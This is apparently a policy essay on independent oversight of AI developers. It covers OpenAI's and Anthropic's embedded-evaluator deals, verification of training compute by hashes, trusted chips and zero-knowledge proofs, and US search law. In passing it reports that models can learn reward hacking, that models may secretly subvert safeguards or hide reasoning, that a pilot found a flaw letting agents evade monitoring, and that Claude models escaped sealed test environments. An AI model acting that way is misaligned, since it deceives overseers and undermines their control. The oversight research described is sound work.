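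Accenture's independence is open to question. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for assessors to be "meaningfully independent". They said assessors should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, have other significant business with one, or receive payment that depends on their findings.

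Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business. In a partnership announced nine months earlier (Anthropic, 2025), the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. The evaluation fees may not matter much to so large a company. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, or about $200 million a year. Even if Accenture received all of that money, it would equal about 0.3% of the company's roughly $70 billion in reported annual revenue. The fees would matter far more to Faculty, and Accenture has an interest in Claude's good reputation beyond the fees because it helps clients use the model.

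Anthropic says governments or a shared fund should provide the money in the long term. It is also in talks with METR, which would use its own money. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. However, critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Assessors can also depend on a developer that doesn't pay them. When METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

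### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. The company said the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, ITPro reported. Each agreement covers a particular question. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

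| Assessor | What it examines | Access and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected code, data, training records, checkpoints and staff | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Samples of that run's checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | Findings, with possible redactions |
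| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, test results, safety documents and researchers | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI using Goodfire's own analysis software | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

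In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the software gives a high score when the model only pretends to finish its work, the model will learn to pretend, so this form of training is an obvious place to check for learned cheating.

Apollo, a research group that tests AI models for deception, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see records of the model's attempts during training, along with its available reasoning and the rewards it received. These records should help test the first claim,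 because an evaluator who could only talk to the finished model would have to guess what had earned a reward.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not withhold or redact something merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and must list the questions it could not assess.

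Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but there may be no other evidence for some of the most useful things an engineer knows. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, but readers would not learn what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

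These terms are still better than those of a trial in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One weakness could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed.

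The trial is the best evidence so far that deeper access helps inspectors find weaknesses. The researchers could look for gaps in the monitoring because they had the internal code and documentation. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

METR's new agreement lets it set its own priorities within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Finding no problems in one run, even the largest, would be weak evidence about the others, because each may reward different behaviour.

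Transluce, a research lab that studies AI models' behaviour, and OpenAI also plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access. It would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is close to what a regulator needs to know under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Mowshowitz points out that none of the current assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

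Goodfire's work is the least like an inspection. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. This work may well make models safer, but an authority could not treat it as independent evidence of compliance.

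### Approved interviews and the October dismissals

Many AI safety researchers complained that OpenAI's agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages.

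Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides whom to approve. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose 400 people worked on a training programme and five of them know that the company ignored a bad test result. If an assessor interviewed ten of the 400 at random, it would have a 12% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If the company chose the ten, it could reduce that chance to zero. The assessor is therefore most likely to hear about the result if one of the five comes forward, and some will not if their employer has to know first.

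OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet approved and have a process for obtaining official statements about things they learn informally. A spokesperson said that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Another employee called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for checking the relevant safety claims.

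OpenAI's reply is reasonable on Slack messages, because access to thousands of them would expose staff who have nothing to do with safety. Searching only messages about a particular training run would reduce this harm. The reply is much weaker on interviews, because an employee who wants to talk to an assessor has already consented to the exposure.

The question of who may talk to outsiders became more pressing in October, when OpenAI fired three employees for, in a spokesperson's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (CNBC, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

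Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who tells an assessor something the company considers confidential may be both helping the assessment and breaking a company rule. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. A law could reduce this fear by protecting employees who give information to an authorised assessor, even when it is confidential.

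Access to people and records is also of little use without enough time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at first had two days on site, and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong.

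### How inspection can harm a developer

Inspection can hurt a developer in several ways, so OpenAI's restrictions serve purposes beyond avoiding criticism. However, each safeguard makes the inspector's work harder.

Theft of the model's weights would be the worst loss. The usual safeguard is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let assessors run experiments through an interface, or on site with company equipment. In the summer trial, researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. An assessor who works this way can run only the experiments the system allows. The company may also record every file the assessor opens, which helps trace a leak but also lets the company see what the assessor suspects.

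Leaked methods would mainly help competitors. To prevent leaks, developers can require non-disclosure agreements, show documents only in a supervised room and redact published reports. These measures make the inspector's findings less credible, because readers cannot examine the withheld evidence. Redaction is easier to justify when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but only until someone has confirmed that the developer fixed it.

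*Inspectors who later work for rivals* cannot forget what they have learned, even if they take no documents. Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared assessors could carry proprietary information to competitors. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will assess other developers as well as Anthropic. The firm could therefore carry ideas between them by accident, even if no one changes jobs. Assessors could assign separate teams to each developer, and contracts could impose a waiting period before someone joins a rival. Both would be hard for a small organisation such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

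*Exposed staff and customer data* is a smaller problem if the developer removes names and provides samples instead of complete records. The inspector may lose very little evidence this way when checking a test of whether a model deceives users. The loss is much greater if the inspector is trying to find out who knew about a failed test and approved the release anyway, because the names are then part of the evidence.

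*Lost time* affects both the staff who supervise assessors and the release of new models. If a developer expects a model to earn $50 million a week, an assessment that delays its release by four weeks costs $200 million. Starting the assessment four weeks earlier avoids the delay, but the developer may keep changing the model, and the assessors would then have tested a different version from the one the public receives. Embedding assessors during training avoids some of this conflict because they do not have to wait for a finished model.

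Most of these feared harms have not been documented. The technical risk is real, since researchers have recovered parts of a model's design from its outputs in experiments. But Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that safeguards from other industries can probably control the risks. The companies' fear that assessors will take secrets to rivals is plausible, but most assessors have only just begun the work, so it is still a prediction.

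The clearest documented harm from outside testing has been accidental. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered the systems of real organisations. Confidentiality agreements would not have prevented this. An authority that approves assessors to run dangerous tests should therefore check their competence and equipment as well as their discretion.

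### When the law requires an audit

The autumn agreements are voluntary. OpenAI links them to its commitments under the White House Accord of September 2026, which encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the text leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. A company that gave its auditor very little access could still claim to have met its commitments.

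California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry for them, and a second bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed such organisations in 2025 as private bodies that a government would license to test whether developers meet safety criteria. A registry or a licence can help exclude auditors who are incompetent or too close to a developer, but neither gives an auditor the right to access a company's systems unless a law adds one.

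As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would require larger developers to undergo annual compliance audits, and the very largest to submit to a further system of independent verification, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

A compliance audit and an embedded assessment provide different evidence. An auditor might find that a developer ran every test its safety framework promised, but not notice that the tests were too easy. Apollo might find that training had taught a model to hide its reasoning without examining whether managers followed the framework. Someone assessing a legal duty to test models properly would need both kinds of evidence, but neither is necessary for assessing a simple duty to publish a framework.

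Even if an audit is compulsory, the auditor may not be independent. When the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor could lose its next contract by writing an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the large developers for revenue could start approving everything. If auditors needed a government licence, they would also risk losing it for a lax audit. Paying them from a common fund, as Anthropic suggests for the long term, would address the incentive more directly, though the developers contributing to the fund would still want a say in how it was run.

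A statute could also settle the points on which OpenAI's assessors now need the company's consent. It could let the auditor choose whom to interview, allow staff to approach the auditor in confidence, and require every published report to state what the developer withheld. These provisions would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, while leaving most of the safeguards for its secrets in place. None of them would require the auditor to copy the weights or publish a training method.

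## Verifying compliance without exposing secrets

An assessor who reads a developer's training code learns its methods and will still know them after the inspection, even under a confidentiality agreement. Some researchers therefore want a machine to read the code, so that the inspector learns whether the developer followed the rule and as little else as possible. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects such tools to make rules on AI credible while letting companies and governments keep their secrets.

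Most of the proposed tools use a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. Suppose the developer that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP gives the regulator a hash of its compute log on the day training ends. The regulator cannot read the log from the hash, but if it demands the log a year later, it can detect any edits because the edited log's hash would not match. The hash does not show that the original log was accurate, so the regulator also needs evidence from the chips.

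### Shavit's design for monitoring chips

Random checks of a developer's chips work only if each chip holds some evidence of what it has done. Shavit proposed in 2023 a way to create that evidence and to check it without reading the developer's files:

1. **The chip logs a fingerprint.** A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, the chip's built-in software pauses the work, copies that piece to the developer's own storage and logs a hash of it. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in false weights just beforehand.
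2. **The developer keeps a training record.** It contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints from along the way. The inspector receives only hashes of these files.
3. **The inspector examines some chips.** For each one, the inspector confirms the serial number, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A developer that does not want visitors can send the chips to a neutral site.
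4. **A trusted cluster recomputes parts of the run.** The developer loads the parts of the record that the inspector has chosen into an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the files match their hashes, starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. The two need only be very close, because small rounding differences build up on real hardware.
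5. **The cluster applies the rule.** It can add up the compute, measure how much of the training used reinforcement learning, or test the final model. It then reports whether the developer passed.

The design relies on the weights being an almost unique product of the data and settings. A false record should therefore produce weights that differ from those the chip logged.

The inspector learns which chips the developer owns, the hashes, a few basic measurements such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and the verdict. The cluster handles the data, weights and code, but it has no outside connection and no permanent storage. Inspectors learn very little about each run, but the design has a privacy drawback. They cannot tell from a hash whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the developer must keep and submit records for every run on a sampled chip, including many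 that the rule does not cover.

Much of this did not exist in 2023, and Shavit listed the missing parts as problems to solve. The hardest was proving that a training record was genuine. Researchers had already defeated the earlier technique on which he based the recomputation, and a determined developer might spend more on a convincing forgery than on the training itself.

As a defence, he suggested requiring developers to start every run from weights produced by a known random-number generator, so that they could not pass off one long run as several short ones. Developers could also be required to log a hash of their data before training, when they cannot yet know what weights the chips will record. Logging data in advance does not suit reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during the run. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

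### Recomputation in a facility both sides trust

Recomputation takes little computing power when the inspector checks only a sample. Suppose a training record has 1,000 segments and the cluster repeats 30 of them, chosen at random, using about 3% of the original run's compute. If the developer falsified 100 segments and the cluster detects every false segment it repeats, the chance of catching at least one is about 96%.

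The developer also has to make its training repeatable, which slows it down. Chips normally add numbers in an order that varies slightly between runs, which changes the rounding. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) found that forcing exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. Some ways of splitting a larger model between chips would cause a much greater slowdown. Storage is a smaller problem. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so copies from 100 training steps need about 81 terabytes, which is modest for a company that trains such models.

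Finding a cluster that both sides trust is harder, because the developer must believe that it will not leak secrets and the inspector must believe that its results are accurate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they were considering rival governments, each able to tamper with chips before delivery. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful, and suggests in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that serious effort could produce a mutually verified data centre and purpose-built monitoring hardware within a few years. A regulator and a company in the same country should find it easier to agree on a cluster, because both might accept equipment that an independent laboratory had bought and tested.

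### Confidential computing

Confidential computing removes the need for a separate facility. The chip encrypts the data it is working on, so even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. The chip then signs a report of which program it ran. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip.

For example, the regulator could write a short program that adds up the operations in a developer's logs and outputs only "above 10^26" or "below 10^26". The developer reads the program, confirms that it does nothing else, and runs it on a protected chip. The regulator receives the answer with a signed report that includes the program's hash. The regulator then knows, without seeing the logs, that this exact program produced the answer.

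The signature does not show that the logs are complete. If the developer leaves out a month of training, the chip will correctly add up the remaining months. The program therefore needs input from a source the developer does not control, such as the fingerprints in Shavit's design or a compute provider's records.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, already on the market, support confidential computing, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers usable today for low-sensitivity work at limited scale. Secrets as valuable as a leading model's weights would need much better security. The inspector has to trust Nvidia's design and the factory that made the chip. The developer also has the chip in its own building, and Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat such protections. He would still inspect some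 chips by hand, since most such attacks leave physical damage.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna wants to prove to Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the colours were the same, Anna could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. When she succeeds, Ben knows that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

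A developer could similarly prove that it carried out a training step correctly without revealing the data or weights, both of which it had committed to with a hash. The proof relies on mathematics, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the chip that produced it. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last.

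Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare several systems, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review others. These are some of the results:

| What the proof shows | Parameters in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| One step of fine-tuning that changes only a small added part | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
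| One use of a finished model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| A finished model's score on a 512-token test | 13 billion | About 2 minutes, partly estimated |

The largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the 405 billion in Llama 3.1 405B. The last result comes from Liang and colleagues' own system. They got the two minutes by adding up the times for separate operations, not by timing one complete proof.

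Checking a proof takes much less computation than making one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds to prove each step of a small fine-tuning job, so 10,000 steps would take about two days. The developer can fold the proofs of all the steps into one certificate, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes, and a laptop could check the final proof of the fine-tuning job in about a fifth of a second. The developer therefore does most of the computing, and any number of regulators could check the same certificate.

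Nobody can afford to prove a whole frontier training run in this way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the proof would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training. For a $100 million run, that is $50 trillion.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid this by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run and linking them to independent records of the traffic between machines. They estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They have not built it, and they list 13 open problems and estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which include several of the best-known recent models.

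Some developers may instead prove something about the finished model. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer first commits to the weights, then the auditor chooses the test, and the developer proves the model's score on it. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. The work required does not depend on how long training took, but the proof shows nothing about how the developer trained the model.

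In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) showed that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that consults an outside source, such as a human judge or a physical experiment, unless the source adds a cryptographic signature to its answers. This theoretical limit holds however much time both sides have. If doctors signed their ratings of a model's medical advice, a developer could prove, without publishing the advice, that these doctors had approved it, but not that they were good judges.

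### Six layers of verification

An authority can use several tools in case one fails. Baker and colleagues, some of whom work at the research organisation RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews to describe six ways of checking large-scale use of AI chips. They call each one a layer because a full version of it could verify compliance by itself and would also cover gaps in the others.

| Layer | What it watches | Main weakness |
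|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Traces of each chip's own activity | Technical problems remain, and the inspector must trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with the declared work | Someone has to recompute part of the work in a trusted cluster |
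| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | What employees say, and whether their accounts agree | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | What agencies learn from informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three could be ready soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress. For example, inspectors would need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and to recognise data constructed to fool a recomputation. Some taps and sensors have the advantage that an authority could add them to chips already in use.

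Combining layers helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss a breach 30% of the time and fail independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice, some failures would coincide. A developer that gives a secret project to five loyal engineers weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and a flaw in a trusted cluster could spoil the analysis of both taps and sensors.

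An authority that starts verification soon will have to rely on the methods that protect secrets least. Interviews are ready now, but an engineer who answers questions may reveal almost anything. Taps, sensors and chip features could pass their data to a machine that reports only whether the rules were followed, but they are the least ready. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to be narrow in scope and their reports to be kept from the public, which would limit how much is exposed.

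Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research, but they similarly conclude that physical access can often substitute for them. To verify where chips are, for instance, inspectors could count them and install cameras instead of waiting for chips that securely report their own location. Privacy-preserving technology therefore serves partly to reduce the access that an authority would otherwise demand.

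### A near-term proposal for rivals

The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system that rival governments could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using mostly standard parts. The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

Network taps would copy all the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. The developer would keep the data and the inspector would receive only hashes of it. Later, the inspector would pick some of the hashes at random, and the developer would have to feed the matching data into an isolated room in its data centre. The room would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set would repeat the servers' work and check it against the rule, and a verdict would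 leave the room only if all the sets agreed.

The developer also receives an exact copy of everything the inspector's devices send, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the signal contains nothing else. Each side therefore needs to trust only its own computers and a few simple parts that both can examine under a microscope, such as glass splitters for the optical cables.

Sampling keeps the workload small. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the recorded work broke the rule, however large the data centre is.

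The system would protect data by using cameras, sensors and perhaps guards to monitor who enters the data centre and which machines they touch. Employees would give up some privacy to keep their employer's secrets safe.

Training is also harder to monitor than a finished model answering users, because the chips exchange far more data. In the comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, its author suggested starting with models in use and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. A commenter objected that exact repetition requires control of all the software involved, which could make monitored data centres so slow and expensive that work would move elsewhere. Another asked about data centres the inspector doesn't know about. The author agreed that this problem was important but left it outside the design.

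A third objection was that the system would rely on AI models for some judgments, such as whether a customer's use was forbidden, and these models could raise false alarms. If they did so often, inspectors would learn to ignore the alarms, and cheating could be mistaken for another error. The author has no agreed procedure for distinguishing errors from cheating.

### What technology cannot settle

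Technology can remove part of the trade-off between enforcement and secrecy. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, outsiders can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, the amount of compute, its division between training and use, the rough location of chips and the origin of training data. A machine can count these or match them with a record. A program could settle the dispute between the regulator and the developer that reported 8 × 10^25 by outputting a single word, but the two would first have to agree whether to count the developer's teacher model, because a program cannot apply an unsettled definition.

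A machine can check a proof that a model passed a safety test, but it cannot determine whether the test was a good one. Suppose a developer proves that its model refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests that an auditor chose. Even if the proof is flawless, the requests may have been too easy, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. To choose better requests, the auditor would want to know how the developer trained the model, which the proof was designed to hide. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading such a proof as a broader guarantee of safety.

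A proof about declared chips cannot show that the developer has no others, so an authority still needs sales records, a register of clusters and employees who are willing to talk. Shavit accepted this limitation and made tracking chips from the factory onwards a third part of his design.

Verification also requires trusted hardware. According to the near-term proposal, specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon without changing the layout that an inspector would compare with the plans. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this problem by letting the inspector trust the calculation, but the inspector still needs a reliable tap or sensor to know that the numbers came from the real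 training run.

A failed check may expose secrets. If a hash doesn't match, the cause may be fraud, a software error or a damaged disk, and someone may have to open the files to find out. A law can still promise that officials will see only the result unless a check fails, and set out what they may open first if it does.

### Chips that refuse forbidden runs

An authority would have less reason to inspect if chips could not carry out a forbidden training run. Nvidia used built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips, though it had to reinstate one such limit in 2021.

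For AI training, Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting the connections between chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection could carry text to users but would be too slow to exchange the updates needed for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to any code. Newer training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit.

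Scher and Thiergart also discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), in which a secure processor beside each AI chip controls which other chips it may work with, and an enclosure can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

Blocking suits a size cap because a machine can count operations and connections. Blocking cannot make a developer report honestly or test a model well, and a forbidden training method would be hard to detect automatically. It also makes no sense for a reporting threshold, since a run above the threshold is lawful.

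The legal scholar Michael Rich posed the general question in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013). A familiar example of making a crime impossible is a car that will not start if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. This lock spares drivers from police checks, but it invites several objections, most of which also apply to similar controls on chips.

People sometimes have a good reason to break a rule. A driver who has had two drinks may need to take an injured child to hospital. In an ordinary car, the driver can go and explain the decision to a court afterwards, but a car with an alcohol lock would not start. Similarly, a developer might need a training run above the cap to build a defence against a model that criminals had stolen. A court could excuse the run afterwards, but a chip that enforced the cap would prevent it from happening. An emergency override would help, although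 criminals and foreign governments would then try to obtain it.

Breaking a law can also be the way to get it struck down. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives only after police arrested two people. If a device had made contraception impossible, there would have been no arrests to contest. AI developers depend less on test cases because they can afford to challenge the blocking requirement itself.

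Errors also do more immediate damage when chips enforce the rules. A developer wrongly accused of a breach can keep working until the authority proves its case, but a chip that wrongly detects a breach stops the work at once. If chips misjudge 1% of 2,000 large lawful jobs, they will stop 20 of them, possibly including a weather forecast.

Some people also object that a person who cannot break a rule cannot choose to obey it. This matters for a citizen's moral life but hardly matters for a company.

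The most serious objection in the case of AI is that whoever can update the software that blocks runs above 10^26 FLOP could lower the limit to 10^24, or block a political opponent's company, without passing a law. An official who abused this power could decide who is able to train AI at all, a risk beyond the theft of secrets that inspection alone may allow. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

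## Limits on searches and forced disclosure in United States law

Most tools that could check a training run without exposing it are not ready, so an American authority that wanted to inspect one soon would have to demand records or enter a building. The US Constitution limits both. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, the First restricts what the government can force people to say, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A judge reviewing an AI inspection law would have to reason from cases about warehouses, junkyards, hotels and, most recently, lobster boats.

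### When a demand counts as a search

Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on private property to gather information, or when they violate a person's reasonable expectation of privacy. An inspector who enters a data centre is clearly conducting a search. Fitting a meter to a developer's chips would probably count too, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that police had searched a suspect's car by attaching a GPS tracker to it.

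Courts are more lenient about demands for documents. Under *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), an agency's demand must be limited in scope, relevant in purpose, and specific enough that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome. A demand for the calculation behind the developer's reported figure of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would easily meet this standard, but a demand for every record of the company's research that year might not.

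Consent also makes a search lawful, so the assessors OpenAI and Anthropic have invited in need no warrant. If a legislature made those voluntary arrangements mandatory, it could no longer rely on consent.

### Warrants without suspicion

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors needed a warrant to enter the home of a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let them in. On the same day, in *See*, the Court extended the rule to business premises, ruling on the case of a man who had turned away a fire inspector from his locked warehouse.

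These warrants are much easier to get than the ones police need in a criminal case. Under *Camara*, the inspection only has to follow reasonable standards, such as the age of the buildings in an area or the time since the last visit. The inspector does not have to suspect that a particular building breaks the rules. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required workplace safety inspectors to get warrants, but let them base those warrants on a general enforcement plan drawn up from neutral criteria.

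An AI authority could therefore get a warrant by showing that the law requires a yearly visit to every data centre above a certain size, and that this one is due. Having a computer choose the chips at random would also help, because the official then could not be singling out a company for other reasons. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the developer, so the visit can still be a surprise.

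### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

Inspectors can do without a warrant in a "closely regulated" industry. The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court reasoned that people who enter such a business know that the government watches it closely, and so can expect less privacy. It set three conditions:

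1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law is a good enough substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Supporters of AI inspection have a reasonable case that the exception for closely regulated industries should cover frontier developers. When the Court refused to apply it to hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), one reason was that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Few people would now say that about training the most capable models, and some developers have asked for regulation. New York makes large developers register and pay for the office that supervises them, so they have reason to expect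 official scrutiny.

The AI industry's youth does not by itself rule out warrantless inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections, the Court warned against relying only on how long the government had regulated an industry. It pointed out that under that approach, officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant, however carefully the legislature had designed the inspections.

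Opponents can reply that in *Patel* the Court counted only four industries it had placed in this category in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. The Court feared that adding hotels would let a narrow exception swallow the rule. California's duties for frontier developers date only from January 2026, and the federal measures are voluntary. Most of the state duties also require developers to publish or report something rather than to train a model in a particular way, whereas mining law regulates how a mine owner ventilates a tunnel.

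Under current laws, the opponents probably have the better argument. A federal licensing law with detailed safety rules would strengthen the other side, but a legislature cannot make an industry closely regulated merely by calling it that. It would be safer to write an inspection law that still works if a court rules that the exception does not apply.

### Review before a penalty

*Patel* shows that such a law needs to let a business have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before it is penalised for refusing. The Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on request, because owners who refused could face criminal penalties without any chance of such a review. Without that chance, officers could exceed their powers or use inspections to harass hotels and their guests.

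Prior review by a judge need not slow most inspections, because it happens only when a company objects. The authority sends a formal demand, and the company can either comply or ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand before any fine applies.

Los Angeles argued that hotels would use the delay to falsify their registers. The Court answered that police could guard a register while a judge considered the demand, or get a warrant without notice. If a developer had already filed a hash of its training logs, the regulator could safely wait for the judge. But the hash would also weaken a claim under *Burger* that surprise inspections of the logs were necessary.

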